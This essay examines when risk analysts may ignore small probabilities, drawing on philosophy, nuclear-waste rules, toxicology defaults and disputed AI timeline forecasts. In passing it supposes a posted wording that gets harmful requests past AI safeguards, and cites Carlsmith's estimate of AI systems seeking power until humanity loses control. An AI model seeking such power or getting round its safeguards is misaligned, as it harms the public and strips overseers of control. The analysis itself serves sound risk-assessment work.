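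Suppose an analyst is sure that one of a hundred organisations will be the first to lose control of a powerful model, and that each is equally likely to be the first. Each then has a 99% chance of not being the first. If she can take for granted anything at least 95% likely, she can assume this of every organisation in turn. Together, those assumptions imply that none of them will lose control, which contradicts her certainty that one will.

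Regulators and courts reason in much the same way, and Ebert and colleagues call the pattern *checklist reasoning*. In their example, a woman worries about being late for a meeting. A friend tells her that only a breakdown or a traffic jam could make her late, that the risk of each is low, and that her risk of being late is therefore low. On the probabilistic account of risk, this inference is invalid, because the chance that at least one of two things happens can be greater than the chance of either one. A fair die, for example, has a one-in-six chance of showing a five and the same chance of showing a six, but a one-in-three chance of showing a five or a six.

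De minimis risk management depends on the inference being valid. Suppose a breakdown and a traffic jam are the only ways of being late, and each falls below the cut-off. The risk manager then takes no measures against either, and so none against lateness, even if lateness itself is above the cut-off. Ebert and colleagues point out that criminal courts rely on the same inference. To convict someone of theft, a court typically needs proof that he took the property, intended to keep it and lacked the owner's permission, and it applies the standard of reasonable doubt to each element separately. If each element were 95% certain and they were independent, the chance that at least one was missing would be about 14%. Ebert and colleagues don't assume that these practices are sound and are open to reforming them.

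An AI safety reviewer could easily dismiss a risk above her threshold by splitting it into parts that each fall below it. Suppose she lists ten ways a model might help someone build a biological weapon, finds that each has a probability of 0.8%, and crosses out all ten because her threshold is 1%. If no two of them can happen together, she has crossed out a combined risk of 8%.

The result also depends on how she draws up the list. Smith imagines a man who wants to drill into a wall to hang a painting. One in 10,000 similar houses has asbestos in its walls. Half of these have blue asbestos and half have brown, which is equally harmful. The man ignores any outcome with a probability below one in 15,000. If he lists "blue asbestos dust" and "brown asbestos dust" separately, each has a probability of one in 20,000, so he ignores both and drills. If he lists the same risk once, as "asbestos dust",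 its probability is one in 10,000, so he has to take it into account and may well leave the wall alone.

Always using the more detailed list could leave him with no outcomes to calculate with. Smith notes that drilling also releases plaster, wood and concrete, and that with enough chemical detail a person could distinguish millions of outcomes, every one of them below the cut-off, so he would ignore them all. A possible remedy is to ignore an outcome only if it is improbable compared with some other outcome on the list. Then he would never ignore everything, but if the list were so detailed that all the outcomes were about equally improbable, he couldn't ignore any of them.

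### Stable beliefs and a limit on the total

Hannes Leitgeb, a philosopher and logician, tried to rescue the Lockean thesis by adding a condition. In his *stability theory*, a proposition that someone rationally believes must be probable and must stay probable when she learns anything compatible with her beliefs. In the simplest version, a person lists the possibilities and may rule some out only if each one she keeps is more probable than all the ones she rules out combined. In a fair lottery, ruling out any ticket would mean keeping another that is no more likely to win. The condition forbids this, so she can't rule out any ticket and the paradox doesn't arise.

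The analyst with the safeguards can still assume that they will hold, since she gives that a probability of 95% and failure only 5%. But suppose she also distinguishes which of fifty equally likely customers will use the model most, a detail with no bearing on whether the safeguards hold. "The safeguards hold" now splits into fifty possibilities with a probability of 1.9% each. Each is less probable than the 5% possibility she wants to rule out, so she may no longer assume that the safeguards will hold. *Stability and Scepticism in the Modelling of Doxastic States* argues that Leitgeb's theory may be too sceptical for real life, and this case illustrates the worry.

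Leitgeb accepts that what a person may believe depends on how she divides up the possibilities, which he treats as part of her context. What counts as likely enough therefore depends partly on context. His condition doesn't reduce the elevenfold error in the safeguards example either, because a premise can be stable at 95% and an estimate that assumes it can still leave out most of the risk.

A more practical solution is to limit the total probability that an analyst ignores. If the limit is 1%, the probability that at least one of her fixed premises is false must be no more than 1%. Taking them for granted then shifts her risk estimate by at most one percentage point, however many there are. If she split the 1% equally among fifty premises, each would have to be at least 99.98% likely. The limit also prevents the lottery paradox, since she could rule out only ten of the 1,000 tickets.

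With a total limit, the man with the drill can't ignore both kinds of asbestos, because together they exceed one in 15,000. But he could still ignore either one. An analyst who wants a low figure could use her whole limit to exclude the most dangerous possibilities. If her limit is 1% and there is a 1% chance of a situation in which catastrophe is certain, she can leave out a full percentage point of risk without breaking the rule. It would be better to limit the total *risk* she leaves out, which means adding up $P(\text{not } B) \times P(H \mid \text{not } B)$ for each premise. Reasonable upper bounds are enough for this, and she can choose high ones when in doubt.

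Someone also has to decide what the total covers. The analysts of a hundred AI models might each keep the total within 1% in their own report, without anyone checking the sum across all the models.

### May anyone ignore a small probability?

Philosophers dispute whether the de minimis principle is sound, and the question of what to add up is central to that dispute. *Against the De Minimis Principle* (Lundgren and Stefánsson, 2020) begins with an earlier paper in which the philosopher Martin Peterson rejected several ways of setting the threshold.

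Peterson thought any precise threshold would be arbitrary, because nobody can explain why a lifetime risk of 1 in 1,000,000 deserves attention and a very slightly smaller one doesn't. He also rejected the idea that a risk is negligible when it is no greater than the natural risk of the same kind, because natural risks, such as radon, can be dangerous. And he didn't think a risk was negligible whenever nobody could later establish scientifically whether it had led to harm. In an example he took from Sven Ove Hansson, three chemicals each raise the probability of death by half a percentage point. Investigators can identify the victims if the risk without the chemical was almost zero, but if it was already 10%, they can't distinguish the extra deaths from random variation, even though the chemical is just as deadly. Peterson instead proposed a vague limit, with some risks clearly negligible,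 others clearly not, and no sharp boundary between them.

Lundgren and Stefánsson reply that even a vague limit has to vary with the context. A risk of one in 10,000 might be negligible for a village of 100 people, but in a large country it would kill thousands. They then pose a dilemma. To illustrate it, suppose a new chemical gives each of ten million people a one-in-a-million chance of death, and these people live in 10,000 towns of 1,000. In each town the chance that anyone dies is about 0.1%, and each council might reasonably call that trivial. Across all the towns, somebody is almost certain to die, so regulators shouldn't apply the principle town by town. But if they apply it to the whole population over time, they have to consider every other chemical that people will encounter, including those not yet invented. Nobody can do that, and the principle was supposed to save effort.

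They have another objection to ignoring small risks completely. Suppose a committee is choosing between two playground paints that are identical except that one has a tiny chance of causing cancer in children with a rare condition. If the committee ignores that chance, it has to treat the paints as equally good, even though the safer one is plainly better. It would also have to treat a free safety measure against a tiny risk as worthless. Likewise, an AI company that took for granted that its safeguards would hold would see no value in a free backup for them.

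Aven and Seif replied that the principle is a "meaningful and useful perspective for handling risk in practice" (quoted in Stefánsson and Lundgren's 2022 answer, *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*). This claim is more modest than the one critics attack, since a rule of thumb can be useful without belonging in a theory of rational choice. The playground committee can also apply the principle sensibly and still choose the safer paint when it costs no more.

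A bolder defence is that even an ideal reasoner may ignore tiny probabilities. Martin Smith describes a stranger who demands a man's wallet and threatens to order a nuclear strike if he refuses. The man doesn't believe the threat but can't quite rule it out. If the probability is one in a billion and the strike would kill several billion people, keeping the wallet leads to several expected deaths. Under standard decision theory, he should hand it over. This is a version of *Pascal's mugging*, which Nick Bostrom described in 2009. Bradley Monton, Nicholas Smith, Lara Buchak and Petra Kosonen have all suggested discounting very improbable outcomes, for various reasons. Monton thinks that rationality requires this in such cases, while Martin Smith claims only that rationality allows it.

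Smith argues against a probability cut-off, partly because of the asbestos problem and partly because of what he calls a death lottery. Someone draws a ticket from a barrel and, if it is the marked one, kills an innocent person. With enough tickets, the chance of a death is smaller than the chance of a fatal accident on a short drive to the pharmacy. Most people would happily make the drive to buy a friend some painkillers, but would refuse to run the lottery for the same reward, however many tickets it had. No probability cut-off can explain why they would accept the larger risk and refuse the smaller one. Smith would instead use the normalcy account of risk, which lets people ignore outcomes that would be abnormal enough. A fatal accident on a familiar road would be abnormal because it would need a special explanation, whereas drawing the marked ticket wouldn't need one. Checklist reasoning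 also becomes valid on this account, because the outcome "one or the other" is exactly as normal as the more normal of the two outcomes.

For AI risk, this proposal seems to create a worse problem than the one it solves. An AI catastrophe would be unlike anything that has happened before, so it would presumably need a lot of explanation, even for a forecaster who gave it a probability of 10%. An analyst who ignored abnormal outcomes might then have to ignore most of what she was asked to study. Lundgren and Stefánsson have raised three objections to the proposal. Smith responds to them in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* and outlines some ways to modify the proposal.

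### Should the threshold rise with the stakes?

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues that the more disastrous an outcome would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Lewis's Rule of Belief sets a similar standard for claims to know something. Price illustrates his argument with an example from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Doctors in emergency departments accept many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one is much worse.

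Expected loss gives a simple way to make the threshold move. Suppose a possibility is negligible when its probability $p$ times the loss $L$ it would cause is below some fixed amount $c$. Then an analyst may ignore it only if

$$p < \frac{c}{L}$$

and an outcome that would kill ten million people has to be a million times less probable than one that would kill ten. The risk analyst Joseph Fiksel defined de minimis risks by their expected value in 1985, though Lundgren and Stefánsson say that their arguments apply to his version as well.

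Price suggests a figure for AI based on airline safety. Commercial airlines make about 100,000 flights a day and have perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one per ten million flights. He offers this rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that threatens the whole species. In the safeguards example, an analyst who ignores the possibility of failure leaves out a 1% chance of catastrophe, which is 100,000 times Price's limit. If that catastrophe were human extinction, she could ignore the possibility of failure only if its probability were below one in two million.

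Hardly any reassuring premise about AI could pass such a test, so an analyst who applied it strictly would have to weigh nearly all of them. She could still take for granted some premises whose failure would reduce the risk. For example, if the world's chip factories stopped working, the risk from AI would presumably fall, so assuming that they keep running can only make her estimate too high. If that premise is 99% likely, the estimate is too high by at most about 1% in relative terms. A threshold that rises with the stakes therefore makes most sense for premises whose failure would increase the risk.

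Price wrote his paper in response to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. He thinks the journal needed very strong evidence to set the concern aside, and couldn't have had it. His argument doesn't depend on the pessimists being right, because a mistaken dismissal would do so much more harm than a mistaken alarm. That last step is open to question, since delaying a useful technology also does harm. If that harm is large, the threshold for acting on a possibility should be higher than the threshold for including it in an estimate. Price's case is strongest for including it, because an analyst loses very little by giving a possibility some weight.

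The man with the wallet is an obvious problem for Price. If the threshold keeps falling as the threatened damage grows, anyone can force an analyst to consider anything by describing something bad enough. Price grants that the objection is reasonable and says that any practical answer must rely on the expertise of those who raise the concern. He adds that it doesn't matter much for AI at present, because the probabilities people claim are very far from tiny. This seems right about catastrophe as a whole, where he has leading scientists in mind, not a stranger. It is less convincing for single premises, because an analyst could think of any number of bizarre and terrible ways for a premise to fail, and she needs some reason to stop. The defenders of ignoring tiny probabilities give her one. She could let the threshold fall as the stakes rise, but never below some very small probability. She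 would then have to defend that number against Peterson's charge of arbitrariness.

### Where does the probability of the premise come from?

The examples so far have stated that a premise is 95% likely, but in practice an analyst has to estimate that probability. Price recalls a case in which people in the same organisation had very different estimates. After the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers told the official inquiry that they had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of one in 100,000. The physicist Richard Feynman surveyed NASA's engineers, who put the risk at about one in 100. Suppose the premise is that a launch will go safely and the threshold is 99.95%. A manager who believed that NASA had met its target would give the premise a probability of 99.999% and treat it as fixed, while an engineer would give it 99% and have to weigh it.

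The higher the threshold, the harder it is to tell whether a premise passes. A statistical rule of thumb is that if something has never failed in $n$ independent trials, one can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below $3/n$. A company would therefore need about 6,000 cases without a failure to show that its safeguards fail in fewer than 0.05% of comparable cases. For a premise such as "governments will respond sensibly to the first serious AI accident", there are no comparable cases. An expert can put its likelihood at 99.95%, but she probably could not distinguish that from 99%. In the safeguards example, a premise at 99% would leave the fixed estimate at about a third of the overall one.

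The probability of a premise also depends on other premises. Suppose the analyst thinks the safeguards 95% likely to hold because they did well in tests. She has assumed that the tests resembled public use. Call this further premise $C$, and suppose it is 90% likely, and that if it is false the safeguards have only a 30% chance of holding. Then

$$P(B) = 0.95 \times 0.90 + 0.30 \times 0.10 = 88.5\%$$

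So the premise about safeguards passes a 95% threshold only because she fixed $C$, which doesn't pass it. If she weighs $C$, she has to weigh $B$ too.

She could put $C$ to the same test, but its 90% depends on more premises, perhaps about how honestly the testers reported their results. If every premise had to pass before she could use it to judge another, she could never start. She can avoid this by testing one premise at a time while holding the others fixed. That will catch many weak premises, but it can miss several that would fail together, and the premises she holds fixed need some justification other than a probability. In practice she will probably stop checking when her colleagues and readers stop objecting, which means she is relying on context.

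## How do older fields of risk assessment choose their premises?

Analysts in older fields also cannot check every premise, and sometimes a regulator tells them which ones they may take for granted. The American rules for burying nuclear waste are unusually explicit about this.

### Ten thousand years at Yucca Mountain

The US government chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the site for an underground store of nuclear waste. To get a licence, the Department of Energy (DOE) has to estimate how well the site would protect people for the next 10,000 years and beyond. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set limits on what DOE must consider, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted them in its licensing rules, 10 CFR Part 63.

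One of these limits is a numerical cut-off. As of August 2026, the EPA rule required DOE to leave out anything with "less than one chance in 100,000,000 per year of occurring" (eCFR, *Are there limits on what DOE must consider in the performance assessments*). FindLaw gives the same figure for the Commission's rule as of January 2025. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Limits on performance assessments* (2010) already used this yearly figure, but an older version set the cut-off at one chance in 10,000 within 10,000 years of disposal.

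The two versions are equivalent over 10,000 years, because 10,000 times one in 100 million is one in 10,000. They differ over longer periods, which DOE must now also consider. An event just below the yearly cut-off would have about a 1% chance of happening over a million years.

This is very close to the threshold view and shares some of its problems. The cut-off applies to each event separately, and the EPA rule sets no limit on the total chance of the events left out. With a hundred independent events just below the cut-off, the chance of at least one occurring in the first 10,000 years would be about 1%. DOE could also try to split one kind of volcanic eruption into many rarer kinds, like the man who listed blue and brown asbestos separately. But *NRC Requirements for Performance Assessment*, an older text of the Commission's rules, required DOE to give a technical basis for including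 or excluding specific events, so a reviewer could challenge the split.

The regulators also set different likelihood cut-offs for different kinds of assessment. Under the older wording, DOE had to ignore "unlikely" events when it assessed groundwater or human intrusion (people breaking into the buried waste, for instance by drilling), but had to consider them when it assessed the danger to individuals. "Unlikely" meant a chance between one in 10 and one in 10,000 over 10,000 years, so an earthquake with a one-in-1,000 chance over that period would count in the assessment of danger to individuals but not in the other two.

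The EPA rule also lets DOE skip an event above the cut-off if including it wouldn't significantly change the results for the first 10,000 years. Like the error formula, this exception depends on how much a premise affects the results.

The regulators took a different approach to people. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Required characteristics of the reference biosphere* (2009) states that "DOE should not project changes in society, the biosphere (other than climate), human biology", or in human knowledge or technology. DOE must assume that these stay as they were when it submitted its licence application, but it must vary the geology, hydrology and climate, using "cautious, but reasonable assumptions". The EPA's rule, in GPO's *How must DOE take into account the changes that will occur*, has nearly the same wording.

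Society and technology will almost certainly change over 10,000 years, so the premise that they stay the same would fail any likelihood threshold. The regulators fixed the things that change fastest and told DOE to vary the things that change slowest. This makes sense if they wanted to separate what experts can model from what they can't, since geologists can study how a mountain has behaved over millions of years, but nobody knows how people in Nevada will live in the year 9000.

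The rule doesn't give a reason for holding society constant. One plausible reason is that it stops everyone involved from choosing a convenient future. Otherwise, DOE might have assumed that doctors will soon cure cancer, an opponent of the site might have assumed that future Nevadans will forget about the waste and farm on top of it, and neither could have proved the other wrong. With society held constant, they have to argue about the rock and the containers.

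DOE carries out the study, but the regulators choose this premise, which partly answers the complaint that the context view lets whoever commissions a study choose its answer. The result is still only a conditional estimate of how well the site would protect people who live much as Nevadans did at the time of the application. It doesn't predict how many people the waste will harm.

An AI regulator could copy the procedure, but probably not the premise that technology stays constant. Water seeps through rock at much the same rate whatever people invent, whereas the risk from AI depends heavily on what they invent next. An analyst who held technology constant could still estimate the risk from an existing model over the next few months, but an estimate for the rest of the century would leave out the more capable systems that people are mainly worried about.

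### Default assumptions in toxicology

Toxicologists often have to estimate the danger of doses that are too small to study directly. Suppose that 100 units of a chemical per day cause cancer in an extra 10% of laboratory rats, and that a city's residents get 1 unit per day from their drinking water. An experiment would need an enormous number of rats to detect the effect of 1 unit, so toxicologists have to assume how the risk changes between 100 units and 1.

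A common assumption for chemicals that cause cancer is the *linear no-threshold model*, in which the extra risk is proportional to the dose, however small the dose is:

$$\text{extra risk} = \text{slope} \times \text{dose}$$

Here the slope is 10% divided by 100, or 0.1% per unit. If people respond as rats do, which is another assumption, a dose of 1 unit gives each person an extra risk of 0.1%. In a city of a million people, that means 1,000 extra cases of cancer. But the result at 100 units is also compatible with the body being able to deal with any dose below 5 units, in which case there would be no extra cases.

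The linear model is a *default*, an assumption that analysts take from guidance or standard practice when they lack good data. In *An extended method for evaluating assumptions deviations in quantitative risk assessment*, Bani-Mustafa, Flage and colleagues quote a definition that separates defaults from assumptions made for one particular assessment. An analyst has to justify each assumption she makes for a particular assessment, but she can use a default without doing so, and anyone who wants to replace it has to justify the change.

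American regulators got their framework for risk assessment largely from a 1983 National Research Council report known as the Red Book. The Council's *Science and Decisions* (2009), which the National Academies describe as a complement to the Red Book, complained that some complex assessments took decades and that many chemicals on the market had never been assessed. Without default assumptions, the delays would presumably be worse, because analysts would have to argue about the shape of the dose-response curve for every chemical.

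Defaults also make it harder to choose a model because of the answer it gives. In an earlier report, the National Academies warned that without uniform guidelines, people might choose models based on whether regulating a substance seemed politically feasible. The committee wanted the EPA to have principles for choosing defaults and for deciding when to depart from them. Without such principles, a manufacturer couldn't tell how much evidence, or what kind, would persuade the agency to make an exception.

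Someone who proposes replacing a default is generally supposed to have strong evidence for the alternative, which must still serve the default's purpose, such as protecting public health. For the chemical in the water, a manufacturer might have to show how the body breaks down small doses, and that it does so in people as well as in rats.

This standard can leave a default in place even when the default is probably false. Suppose the manufacturer's evidence makes it 60% likely that doses below 5 units are harmless, and 40% likely that the linear model is right. That would probably not be enough to displace the default. Weighting the two models by their probabilities gives a risk of 40% of 0.1%, or 0.04%, so an analyst who keeps the linear model reports a risk two and a half times too high. If she switched to the more probable model, she would report no risk and miss 400 expected cases. The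 linear default is the better choice if the aim is to avoid missing a danger. It loses this advantage if the true curve lies above the straight line, because then it also understates the risk.

Aven (2016), in *Risk assessment and risk management*, distinguishes the evidence needed to treat a claim as scientific knowledge from the evidence needed for a practical decision. A toxicologist could reasonably refuse to say that 1 unit of the chemical causes cancer, and still advise the city to filter its water. Aven adds that even extensive testing can't rule out rare failures decades from now. Deciding to disregard them involves values, but in practice laypeople can't make that decision because it takes expert knowledge. Choosing a default seems similar, in that the experts who do it also decide for everyone which kind of mistake would be worse.

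Neither the threshold view nor the context view fully describes defaults. Analysts can use the linear model without showing that it is 95% likely, so it wouldn't pass the threshold view's test. An institution supplies the model, as the context view allows, but strong enough evidence can justify departing from the institution's choice. The 2009 report's chapter on defaults also has a section on characterizing risk under several alternative models. For the city's water, an analyst could report 1,000 cases under the linear model and none under the threshold model.

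AI risk analysts have no comparable set of defaults from a regulator, so each chooses her own premises and has to justify them to readers who may have chosen differently. Defaults for AI would also be harder to write. The linear model can stay in use for decades because human bodies hardly change, but a default about what AI systems can't do might be out of date within a year, which may be less time than a committee needs to approve it.

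### How wrong can an assumption be before it matters?

Terje Aven, a risk researcher at the University of Stavanger, proposed a way to handle assumptions that may well be false. *Practical implications of the new risk perspectives* (Aven, 2013) introduced the term *assumption deviation risk* for the risk that actual conditions will differ from the assumed ones. The analyst estimates how far an assumption could be off, how likely that is, and how that would affect the consequences, then judges the strength of the knowledge behind these estimates.

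Aven wants that last judgement because the same probability can rest on very different amounts of knowledge. One engineer might put a pump's chance of failure at 1% after thousands of tests, while another gives the same figure for a new design because it seems plausible. A decision-maker who saw only "1%" couldn't tell which estimate had more evidence behind it.

In *Incorporating assumption deviation risk in quantitative risk assessments*, Khorsandi and Aven (2017) start from the safety objective and ask how large a deviation from an assumption would violate it. Bani-Mustafa and colleagues turned this approach into a procedure for nuclear plants and gave a short numerical example. Their numbers are easier to follow if we imagine the assumption is about a pump.

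Suppose an analyst assumes that the pump fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed, and finds that the plant meets its safety limit. She thinks the true rate is more like 1.2 in 1,000, so the believed deviation is

$$D = \frac{1.2 - 1}{1} = 20\%$$

She is 90% sure that the assumption deviates from reality. Next she raises the failure rate in her model until the plant only just meets the limit, which happens at 1.6 in 1,000. The assumption therefore has a margin $\mu$ of 60%, and the believed deviation uses up only 20 points of it:

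$$\mu - D = 60\% - 20\% = 40\%$$

Finally, she scores the strength of her knowledge from 1 to 3 on five criteria: how realistic the assumptions are, how good the data are, how well experts understand the phenomenon, whether they agree, and how competent they are. Understanding of the phenomenon makes up 42% of the total. In the example her knowledge is strong, so Bani-Mustafa and colleagues classify the assumption as not critical, and she may keep using it.

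She has assumed something that she is 90% sure is false. Under the threshold view, she could not do this, but it is sensible here because the plant would meet its limit whether or not the assumption is true. Engineers routinely do the same with round numbers.

Bani-Mustafa and colleagues then examined a flood model that the French electricity company EDF had built for a nuclear plant. One assumption was that analysts could estimate the probability of extreme floods by extrapolating from observed river flows to flows that had never occurred. The assessment gave this assumption a 50% chance of deviating from reality, by about 50%, when the margin was only 24%. It was rated very critical even though the knowledge behind it was rated strong. Three of the other nine assumptions were also rated very critical. Bani-Mustafa and colleagues had set the safety limit artificially for the illustration,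 so these results don't mean that the plant is unsafe.

They also show how a cautious assumption can lead to a dangerous choice. When an analyst is only checking whether a plant meets a limit, overstating the risk may waste money but won't make her approve an unsafe plant. But suppose she is choosing between design A, with a true risk of 2 in a million, and design B, with a true risk of 1 in a million. If she estimates A's risk correctly but a pessimistic assumption leads her to put B's at 3 in a million, she will pick A, which is twice as dangerous. The linear default could cause the same problem if a regulator used it for one chemical and a less cautious model for the alternative.

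Eisinger, Hafver and colleagues (2025) write in *Managing assumptions in climate risk assessments using assumption-based planning* that weighing every assumption "quickly becomes infeasible" because a typical assessment has so many. They add that estimating the probability of each assumption tends to introduce new ones, as it did in the safeguards example.

Eisinger and colleagues instead propose monitoring doubtful assumptions after the assessment is finished. They applied their method to an existing study of flood risk in Bergen, Norway, and found 23 assumptions, six of which they rated as high risk. One was that 60 millimetres of rain in an hour represents a once-in-a-century storm. They suggested a *signpost* for it, meaning an event or measurement that would show the assumption was failing. The city could monitor rainfall and sewer capacity, and might also tighten building rules in the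 lowest districts in case the assumption fails.

Their ratings depend only on the strength of knowledge, because they didn't have the models needed to test how much each assumption affected the result. An assumption rated high might therefore hardly matter. They also say they aren't hydrologists and that the results are only meant to illustrate the method.

### Trying the method on an AI safeguard

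Suppose an AI company assumes, using the same numbers as in the pump example, that its safeguards let through one harmful request in 1,000 and that the risk would reach an agreed limit at 1.6 in 1,000. The company has one advantage over the flood analysts, because it can run experiments cheaply. About 20,000 test requests would distinguish the two rates fairly reliably.

But those tests measure the safeguards only against requests the testers thought of. After release, somebody might discover a wording that gets past the safeguards half the time and post it online. For people who used that wording, the failure rate would jump from 0.1% to 50%, a deviation of 49,900% compared with a margin of 60%. Pumps usually wear out gradually, and the failure of one doesn't give people a way to make others fail.

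Analysts have much less experience of such failures than of failing pumps, so they might struggle to say whether the chance of one is 2% or 20%. Bani-Mustafa and colleagues put all likelihoods from 0 to 20% in their lowest band. They call an assumption not critical if it rests on strong knowledge and is unlikely to turn out wrong. An overconfident company that gave its safeguards a 5% chance of failing could therefore classify the assumption that they work as not critical, even though that 5% chance accounted for nearly all of the risk in the earlier safeguards example.

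Scoring strength of knowledge honestly would prevent this, since nobody understands large AI models as well as engineers understand pumps. But then many assumptions about AI would need further analysis, and the company would have no obvious way to shorten the list.

The procedure would leave some assumptions off the list, because it covers only those that change a number in the risk model and calculates the margin for one assumption at a time. For example, "AI systems will go on doing what their users tell them" isn't a number, and if it is false, the model may need scenarios that nobody has put in it.

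Signposts don't require a complete risk model, so they may be the easiest part to borrow. They work best when the world changes slowly enough for someone to notice and respond. Bergen has decades to watch the sea rise, while an AI company might have only weeks between seeing a new capability in testing and releasing the model. Signposts also need someone trustworthy to monitor them. One assumption in the Bergen study was that public agencies would carry out climate adaptation properly. Eisinger and colleagues doubted that signposts would help much with that assumption, because the people responsible for acting on them might not be objective. An AI company that monitors the assumptions behind its own release decision has the same problem.

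## How should a risk estimate treat disputed AI timelines?

An AI risk analyst has to either assume a single arrival date for powerful AI or weigh several possible dates, because she can't assume that technology will stay the same, as the analysts at Yucca Mountain did.

### How far apart are the forecasts?

The AI experts surveyed in April and May 2026 for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive fairly late. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median forecast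 is a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

Those three figures are conditional. Multiplying them by 80% gives overall chances of roughly 20%, 40% and 60%, so the overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s, not in 2050.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues expect a much earlier arrival. They belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*. They all think a *superhuman AI researcher* will probably arrive in 2027. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that *top-expert-dominating AI*, which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, will arrive before 2028.

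Metaculus, which pools its users' forecasts, falls between the two. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) reports that in early 2026 the site gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. By late July, Metaculus's own list of questions showed a forecast of October 2032. Metaculus's milestone is a single system that can pass a long adversarial Turing test, do well on tests of knowledge and programming, and assemble a complicated model car. Assembling the car requires physical skill, which the Forecasting Research Institute's definition leaves out.

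Differences in definition explain some of the gap, since a company could use a superhuman AI researcher internally long before it sold anything that met the Institute's cost limit. But these differences can't explain most of the gap. Top-expert-dominating AI has to beat the best experts, not just the 90th percentile, which makes it the harder milestone in that respect, yet the AI Futures forecasters expect it decades earlier.

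Forecasters' track record supports earlier dates, though by an unknown amount. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. In a small example from the Institute's own survey, the experts' median forecast was that AI would be able to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success by the end of 2026. A new model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May.

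The early forecasts have also moved a great deal. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. Then METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November.

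A group that was this surprised within three months has good reason to change its forecast and to be cautious about the new one. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, an 80,000 Hours review of five kinds of forecaster, found none of them especially reliable and concluded that their forecasts do not settle whether AGI will arrive before 2030.

### Can an analyst assume "before 2035" or "after 2035"?

The Metaculus forecast gives about a 50% chance of arrival by 2033, so the assumption "before 2035" does not meet a 95% threshold. The expert survey gives it a much lower probability still.

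The experts' estimates give more support to the premise "after 2035, or never". The survey has no figure for 2035, but spreading the 25% for 2039 evenly over the years since the survey puts about 16% before 2035. Multiplying that by 80% gives 13%, which leaves 87% for "after 2035, or never". The early years should probably get less than an even share, so the figure might be 90%. To reach 95%, at least three-quarters of the chance of arrival by 2039 would have to fall in the last few years of the period. That is possible, but nothing in the survey supports assuming it.

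An analyst who trusts no single group could average all three. Suppose the probability of "before 2035" is 13% according to the experts, 50–75% according to Metaculus, and 35–100% according to the AI Futures forecasters. The average is then 33–63%. This average is crude because the three groups are forecasting different things, but it puts neither "before" nor "after" anywhere near 95%.

A particular forecaster can be surer than the average. A member of the AI Futures team might put "before 2035" at 96% and fix it with a clear conscience. But the group's forecast for a superhuman AI researcher assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", so it is itself a conditional estimate. Suppose a forecaster gives arrival by 2035 a 96% chance without a slowdown and 60% with one. If a slowdown has a 20% chance, the overall figure is

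$$0.8 \times 96\% + 0.2 \times 60\% = 88.8\%$$

and the premise no longer passes. Lifland and colleagues also urge the industry to pause, so they are hoping that the premise behind their own forecast turns out to be false.

On the threshold view, then, most analysts have to weigh timelines.

### Carlsmith, Google DeepMind and a horizon of thousands of years

In his 2022 report on power-seeking AI, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith treats the arrival of advanced AI by 2070 as one of six probabilities, each conditional on the ones before it. He multiplies them to estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe before 2070. The first, 65%, is the chance that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build AI systems with advanced skills that can plan and understand the world strategically. The others are the chances that people have strong incentives to build such systems (80%), that safe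 ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive (40%), that some of the dangerous ones seek power in harmful ways (65%), that this power-seeking grows until humanity loses control (40%), and that the loss of control amounts to an existential catastrophe (95%).

$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 5.1\%$$

He later raised the total to about 10%. If he had taken the first premise as given instead of weighing it by its probability, his original estimate would have been 5.1% divided by 0.65, or 7.9%. Because 65% is well short of 95%, the threshold view would also require him to weigh the premise.

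But he considered only whether such AI arrives by 2070, not when. His 40% for the difficulty of building safe systems has to apply whether the AI arrives in 2030 or 2065, although researchers would have 35 more years to prepare in the second case. The 5% also excludes any catastrophe after 2070.

Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on AGI safety presents a plan but gives no overall probability of catastrophe. DeepMind assumes that the current way of building AI will continue for the foreseeable future, that AI won't stop improving at human level, and that AI may speed up AI research. It also assumes that capabilities will grow without large sudden jumps as long as inputs such as computing power grow smoothly. Its final assumption is that timelines are uncertain and powerful systems could plausibly arrive by 2030. Because the time may be short, DeepMind looks for safety measures that it could put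 in place quickly if necessary.

Both views would allow DeepMind's treatment of timelines. It looks like an application of the context view, because the plan's purpose explains the focus on 2030. It would also pass almost any threshold, because DeepMind assumes only that nobody knows when powerful AI will arrive, not that it will arrive by 2030, and forecasters disagree widely about the date.

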